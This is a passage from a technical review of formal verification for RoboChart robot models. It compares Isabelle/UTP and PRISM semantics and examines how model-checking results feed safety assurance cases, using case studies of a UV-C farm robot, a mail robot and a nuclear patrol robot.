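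All these probabilistic programs are sequential, meaning they start, compute and finish. Ye and colleagues cover a subset of RoboChart in this way, but most RoboChart models also react to events as they run. For instance, the mail robot's movement machine makes random choices at junctions and exchanges events with the battery machine.

Isabelle/UTP can handle events in models without probabilities. Foster, Baxter and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP*, prove that a state machine in a chemical-detecting robot never deadlocks. It receives gas readings, compares their intensity with a threshold, and either turns towards the source or stops. FDR would need a small set of possible readings and a fixed threshold, while a proof in Isabelle requires neither.

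Foster, Cavalcanti and colleagues treat the state machine as a loop that repeatedly runs its current state and takes a transition. They describe its behaviour with a contract that states what the machine assumes, what holds while it waits for an event, and what holds if it finishes. To be free of deadlock, the machine must always accept at least one event while it waits. An induction law reduces this to a check on each state of the diagram, so Isabelle doesn't have to follow every run. The proof is fully automatic, but the method covers only some RoboChart features and leaves time and probability to other UTP theories.

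The group has planned to combine the two theories since 2019. In 2023, Ye and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle was the difficulty of reasoning about distributions inside `prob'`, which already made sequential proofs hard. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) instead uses interaction trees, which describe a running program by its possible next events and what follows each, to give RoboChart a semantics in Isabelle and to generate a simulator. But the researchers translated the models by hand, and the semantics resolves every nondeterministic choice by a fixed priority. The researchers again left adding probability and a link to Markov chains for future work.

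### Whether the semantics agree

An engineer who proves one property of a robot in Isabelle and computes another in PRISM needs both tools to analyse the same behaviour. RoboChart's probabilistic choices have one meaning in UTP and another through the translation to PRISM. In 2024, Ye and Woodcock added a third by defining a DTMC or MDP directly for each RoboChart model. They did this because PCTL\* formulas describe Markov models, and RoboChart models previously had a Markov meaning only through PRISM. Researchers can compare the translation with this definition, but the definition alone doesn't prove the translation correct, and it doesn't connect either of them to UTP.

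A proof of agreement would show that, for any model in the language both methods cover, the UTP semantics and the generated PRISM model give the same probabilities. Woodcock and colleagues planned to use their semantics to verify a translation to PRISM in this way. Ye and colleagues do not list such a proof among the results of the 2021 mechanisation, and their 2023 paper still describes links between their prover and tools like PRISM as future work.

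The proof would also have to account for differences in what the two semantics describe. A probabilistic design relates the start of a run to its finish, but a robot controller may run until someone switches it off. The PRISM model also passes through locks and in-between states that have no counterpart in the design. A first theorem could therefore cover only the parts of a model that finish, such as the number-picking loop.

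Without a general proof, confidence in the agreement has to come from individual cases. The paint robot cannot serve as one, because its model has no probabilities. Both PRISM and Isabelle have analysed the number-picking program, but it is a single loop and would test only a few of the translation rules.

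## From computed probabilities to a safety argument

Cavalcanti wants people to consider results from these tools when they decide whether a robot is safe to use. In a 2025 interview with Scientific Computing World, *Designing laboratory robots*, she says that developers must provide "the evidence that we can rely on that code" as well as the code itself. The Royal Academy of Engineering's short profile, *Professor Ana Cavalcanti*, describes RoboStar's approach as rigorous enough to provide "reliable evidence of trustworthiness". Yan, Foster and colleagues, including Cavalcanti, argue more specifically in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026) that checks on a RoboChart model can support individual claims in an assurance case, with software keeping the evidence up to date as the robot changes.

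### Hazards, risks and assurance cases

A hazard is something that can harm people, the environment or a business. Engineers calculate its risk by multiplying the severity of the harm by the probability that it occurs, and they call a system safe when no unacceptable risk remains. PRISM can compute the probability, but people have to judge the severity and decide how much risk to accept.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. In an example that Yan and colleagues adapt, the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Two narrower claims support it: engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards, and they have developed the software to a standard that suits those hazards. Each claim is split further until evidence, such as a test report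 or a PRISM result, can support it directly. The example also includes the assumption that engineers have identified every hazard. A model checker can't confirm this, because it examines only what is in the model.

### A person near the farm robot

The fullest attempt to compute a risk from a RoboChart model concerns the farm robot for which Ye and Woodcock counted ticks in an ordinary variable. The robot shines ultraviolet (UV-C) light on strawberry plants at night to control powdery mildew, a fungal disease. Adam, Ye and colleagues, including Cavalcanti and Woodcock, describe it in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025), which first appeared in 2023.

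UV-C light can injure human eyes. An earlier hazard analysis had identified a dangerous situation at the end of a row, where a worker approaches from the side and the robot detects them too late to turn off the light. The analysis rated the severity as critical and the occurrence as probable.

Adam and colleagues divide the area around the robot into three zones. The green zone is more than 7 metres away, the yellow zone is between 3 and 7 metres, and the red zone is within 3 metres. They count an injury as soon as a person enters the red zone.

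In the model, the human, the robot and the detector each have a state machine, and a fourth machine passes ticks to the others. The human moves between zones through probabilistic junctions. The robot spends about ten times as long moving along rows as moving between them, and it pauses if the detector reports someone in the green or yellow zone.

People approach with one of three sets of probabilities:

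| Person | Approach the robot | Approach the yellow zone | Approach the red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less aware | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

There are also three cases for the detector. A high-performance detector detects a person with probability 0.99 in either zone. A normal one does so with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone. If the detector is missing or broken, the probability is 0 in both zones.

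Combining three kinds of person with three detectors gives nine scenarios. Adam and colleagues also report 229 PRISM instances, which are separate property checks, since each scenario needs a new check for every tick at which they want a probability.

The probability of injury is above 0.1 without a working detector and above 0.01 with the normal one. Greater awareness reduces it, but Adam and colleagues conclude that awareness alone doesn't make the risk acceptable. The normal detector reduces the risk by a factor of 10 compared with no detector, and the high-performance one reduces it by a factor of 100.

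These factors depend heavily on how the model represents movement and reaction times, as well as on the detectors' accuracy. If a detector had only one chance to detect a person in each outer zone, the normal detector would miss both times with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, a reduction by a factor of about 6. The high-performance detector would miss both times with probability 0.01 × 0.01, a reduction by a factor of 10,000. In the full model, a person who lingers gives the normal detector more chances, and any delay before the robot pauses limits the benefit of the better detector.

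### The probability at a single tick

The injury query is:

`P=? [F (shuman=inRed & srobot=transitionRow & ticks=t)]`

It returns the probability that, at tick t, the person is in the red zone while the robot is moving between rows. Computing the probability that this has happened by tick t would require `ticks<=t`.

The difference can be large. If a person is determined to reach a robot that has no working detector, they soon enter the red zone and rarely leave, because the model gives them only a 0.01 probability of becoming aware of the risk. The robot keeps returning to the end of a row, so an injury is almost certain in a long enough run. But at any one tick the robot has only about a one in eleven chance of being between rows, so the query should keep returning about 0.1.

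The same applies to the better detectors. A hundredth of 0.1 is 0.001 per tick, but over 100 ticks the probability of an injury could be as high as 0.1. It would be lower if the dangerous ticks tended to occur in the same runs. The factors of 10 and 100 compare the risk at single ticks, and the factors for a whole night's work could be quite different.

### One requirement, from template to evidence

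Adam and colleagues stop at the computed probabilities. Yan and colleagues automate most of the work of putting such results into an assurance case. An engineer first enters a requirement into a template in Kapture, a commercial requirements tool. A program turns the requirement into a formal assertion, and FDR, PRISM or Isabelle checks it against the RoboChart model. Another program then places the result in the assurance case, replacing a placeholder or an older result. Each requirement carries an identifier for the claim it supports, which the program uses to put the result in the right place.

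One of their requirements concerns the mail robot. With a battery capacity of 20 and a charging step of 4, the probability of running out of power must be below 0.5 at each of the eight offices. In Kapture, the entry looks roughly like this:

```
When   batteryCapacity = 20, chargeStep = 4,
       x from {1 to 8}
Until  Finally p=x /\ c=0
Then   probability < 0.5
```

Here `p` is the robot's position and `c` its remaining charge. The program classifies this as a probabilistic requirement and generates an assertion in RoboChart's property language, which RoboTool translates into PCTL. PRISM checks the assertion once for each of the eight offices, taking 40 to 44 seconds per check on a model with 643,972 states, and all the checks pass. The workflow combines the results into a single "true" and attaches it to the claim that model checking has verified the requirement.

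The top-level claim of this assurance case is that the robot delivers the mail, and the requirement gives it little support. A robot with an empty battery is stuck, so it can run out at only one office. If the probability of running out were 1/8 at each of the eight offices, the robot would be certain to get stuck somewhere and would still meet the requirement. The real robot may be almost certain to get stuck, because a robot that wanders at random and keeps accepting requests will probably run out of power eventually.

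The other two requirements for the mail robot are also weak. One requires the robot to make more than 8 moves on average before running out of power, but it starts with 20 units and uses one per move, so it cannot run out in fewer than 20 moves. The other requires only one possible run in which the robot never gets stuck. Yan and colleagues chose these requirements to demonstrate the workflow, which handles them correctly, but a reader who sees only "true" in an assurance case can't tell how weak a requirement is.

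### The other case studies

Yan and colleagues tried the workflow on four robots, with twelve requirements in total.

| Robot | Tool | Properties checked |
|---|---|---|
| Mail robot | PRISM | One probability, one expected value, one possible run |
| Paint robot | FDR | Three required responses, one reachable state |
| Underwater vehicle | Isabelle | Freedom from deadlock |
| Maintenance robot | FDR | One required response, one reachable state, freedom from deadlock and from endless internal activity |

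Only two of the twelve requirements set a bound on a probability or an expected value. The workflow includes a theorem prover for cases like the underwater vehicle, whose safety monitor uses real numbers, which FDR can't handle. Isabelle's automatic tools found the proof.

The two programs that generate assertions and evidence took less than 0.7 seconds for each robot. Entering a requirement in Kapture takes 5 to 10 minutes, but saves the engineer 3 to 10 minutes of writing the assertion and another minute or two of updating the assurance case. The engineer still has to place Isabelle's results in the case by hand.

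If a check fails, the workflow records the failure in the assurance case as evidence that the robot does not meet the requirement. The record doesn't include the cause, so the engineer has to look for a counterexample in the checker, correct the model or the requirement, and run the workflow again. Yan and colleagues assume that an engineer will review the finished case before it goes to a certification authority.

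A controller can also pass a check without meeting the requirement. The paint robot's controller must set the voltage set point to 0 when its 24-volt supply is switched off. The template for this kind of requirement compares only sequences of events. After the power-off event, it forbids everything except further power-off events until the set point becomes 0. A controller that froze at that moment would pass, even though it might leave the high voltage on. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the template doesn't force the required event to happen and plan to add stricter comparisons.

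### Assurance after deployment

An assurance case written before a robot starts work can go out of date. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues at the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum propose a way to keep it current. Cavalcanti was not an author. Louise Dennis, a co-author, now leads a Manchester team that RoboStar announced in October 2026.

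In their example, a robot patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for retrieval if radiation passes a higher one. During operation, monitors would track the assumptions behind the assurance case. They would reopen a claim if an assumption failed or if confidence in the claim fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After a software update, engineers would repeat only the affected checks.

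Abeywickrama and colleagues carried out only the design phase and left the monitors and the handling of updates to future work, so their study offers a plan for assurance in operation but no test of it yet. They did build a plug-in that reruns PRISM and rewrites part of the argument whenever an engineer saves a changed property, but engineers must link the FDR results by hand.

Abeywickrama and colleagues drew a RoboChart model for FDR and wrote a separate PRISM model instead of using RoboTool's translation. Only the PRISM model includes probabilities. It uses fixed values, including a 0.01 probability of entering a forbidden zone on each move and a 0.02 probability of critical radiation at each stop.

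The two models behave differently. One FDR assertion requires every radiation reading to lead to the matching speed command, but nothing in the PRISM model makes the robot wait for that command. After a critical reading at one of the earlier stops, the robot moves on before the switch to emergency mode half the time. Its next reading, which is usually safe, then replaces the critical one before the safety controller has reacted. Generating both models from one diagram should prevent this kind of mismatch, which is a good argument for the RoboStar approach.

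### Five premises

To get from a PRISM result to the claim that a robot is safe enough, an engineer has to accept five premises:

1. The model matches the software and its surroundings.
2. The input probabilities are right.
3. The property captures the hazard.
4. The tools are sound.
5. The result meets an accepted risk threshold.

The farm model is very simple. It contains one person, who chooses each step at random, and a robot that is moving along a row, moving between rows or paused. Adam and colleagues intend it for early development, when engineers are still comparing designs and there may be no finished software for the model to match. They leave verifying the actual control software and hardware to later work.

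When Scientific Computing World asked Cavalcanti whether mathematical proof could become the only form of verification, she said no, because robots wear out and work among people whose movements they cannot predict. RoboStar responds by generating simulations, tests and the final code from the same model. This can keep the software consistent with the model, but engineers still have to find out how people behave around the robot.

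Adam and colleagues assumed the farm study's probabilities for people and detectors. They did not observe how often farm visitors approach a robot, or test a detector to obtain the 0.4 and 0.7. They therefore left the values open for other engineers to replace, and compared nine scenarios. The comparison shows how much the result varies, but not which scenario is closest to a real farm.

The model also makes a fresh random choice at each tick. A detector with a dirty lens is likely to miss the same person repeatedly, so repeated detection attempts may help much less in practice than in the model. Adam and colleagues plan to validate the detector's performance in operation and to monitor the injury property while the robot works.

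Real detectors often use machine learning, which makes their error rates harder to establish. Cavalcanti argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers can describe an AI component's behaviour mathematically and reason about the system around it. She adds that the problem remains unsolved, because claims about the system still depend on work on the component.

It is doubtful that the property captures the hazard for the farm robot, even apart from the choice between "at" and "by" tick t. Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, studied the same kind of UV-C treatment and wrote that people must stay at least 7 metres away to avoid skin and eye injuries. But in the farm model, a person 5 metres from the lamp is unharmed. The query also leaves out injuries that occur while the robot moves along a row, where it spends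 most of its time.

Adam and colleagues chose the move between rows because earlier work had found it to be the riskiest situation, and they say the same method applies to other hazards. They count an injury as soon as someone enters the red zone, however briefly. This assumption is cautious, but it doesn't compensate for a red zone that may be 4 metres too small.

The nuclear study has a similar problem in one of its formulas:

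`P>=1 [F (rad=2 & sw=2)]`

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode. It actually requires that the robot be certain to meet critical radiation and enter emergency mode at some point, so a patrol that finishes without meeting any would count against it. Templates like those of Yan and colleagues can prevent some such errors, but an engineer still has to choose the right template and fill it in correctly.

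Nobody has yet proved that the translation from RoboChart to PRISM agrees with RoboChart's other semantics, but Ye and colleagues point out that they have written the translation down as formal rules, which other researchers can inspect. Where a requirement already had a hand-written assertion, Yan and colleagues compared its result with that of their generated assertion, and the two agreed in every case.

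This is useful evidence, but it covers only a few models. The printed assertion for the paint robot's set point also appears to contain a mistake. After the set point reaches 0, the specification continues as the process for a different requirement, although under the template it should restart from the beginning. Adam and colleagues checked that the farm model never deadlocks, which increases confidence in the model but does not test whether PRISM's probabilities are correct for the diagram.

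The last premise needs a threshold. Adam and colleagues relate their results to safety integrity levels (SILs), the grades that the standard IEC 61508 uses for safety functions. They equate the normal detector's factor of 10 with SIL 1 and the high-performance detector's factor of 100 with SIL 2. These factors measure improvement over having no detector, and even a large improvement can leave too much risk. Adam and colleagues write that the maximum tolerable probability must be "sufficiently low", but give no number. They also don't say how long a tick lasts, so a farmer or regulator cannot convert a probability of 0.001 at one tick into an expected number of injuries per year.
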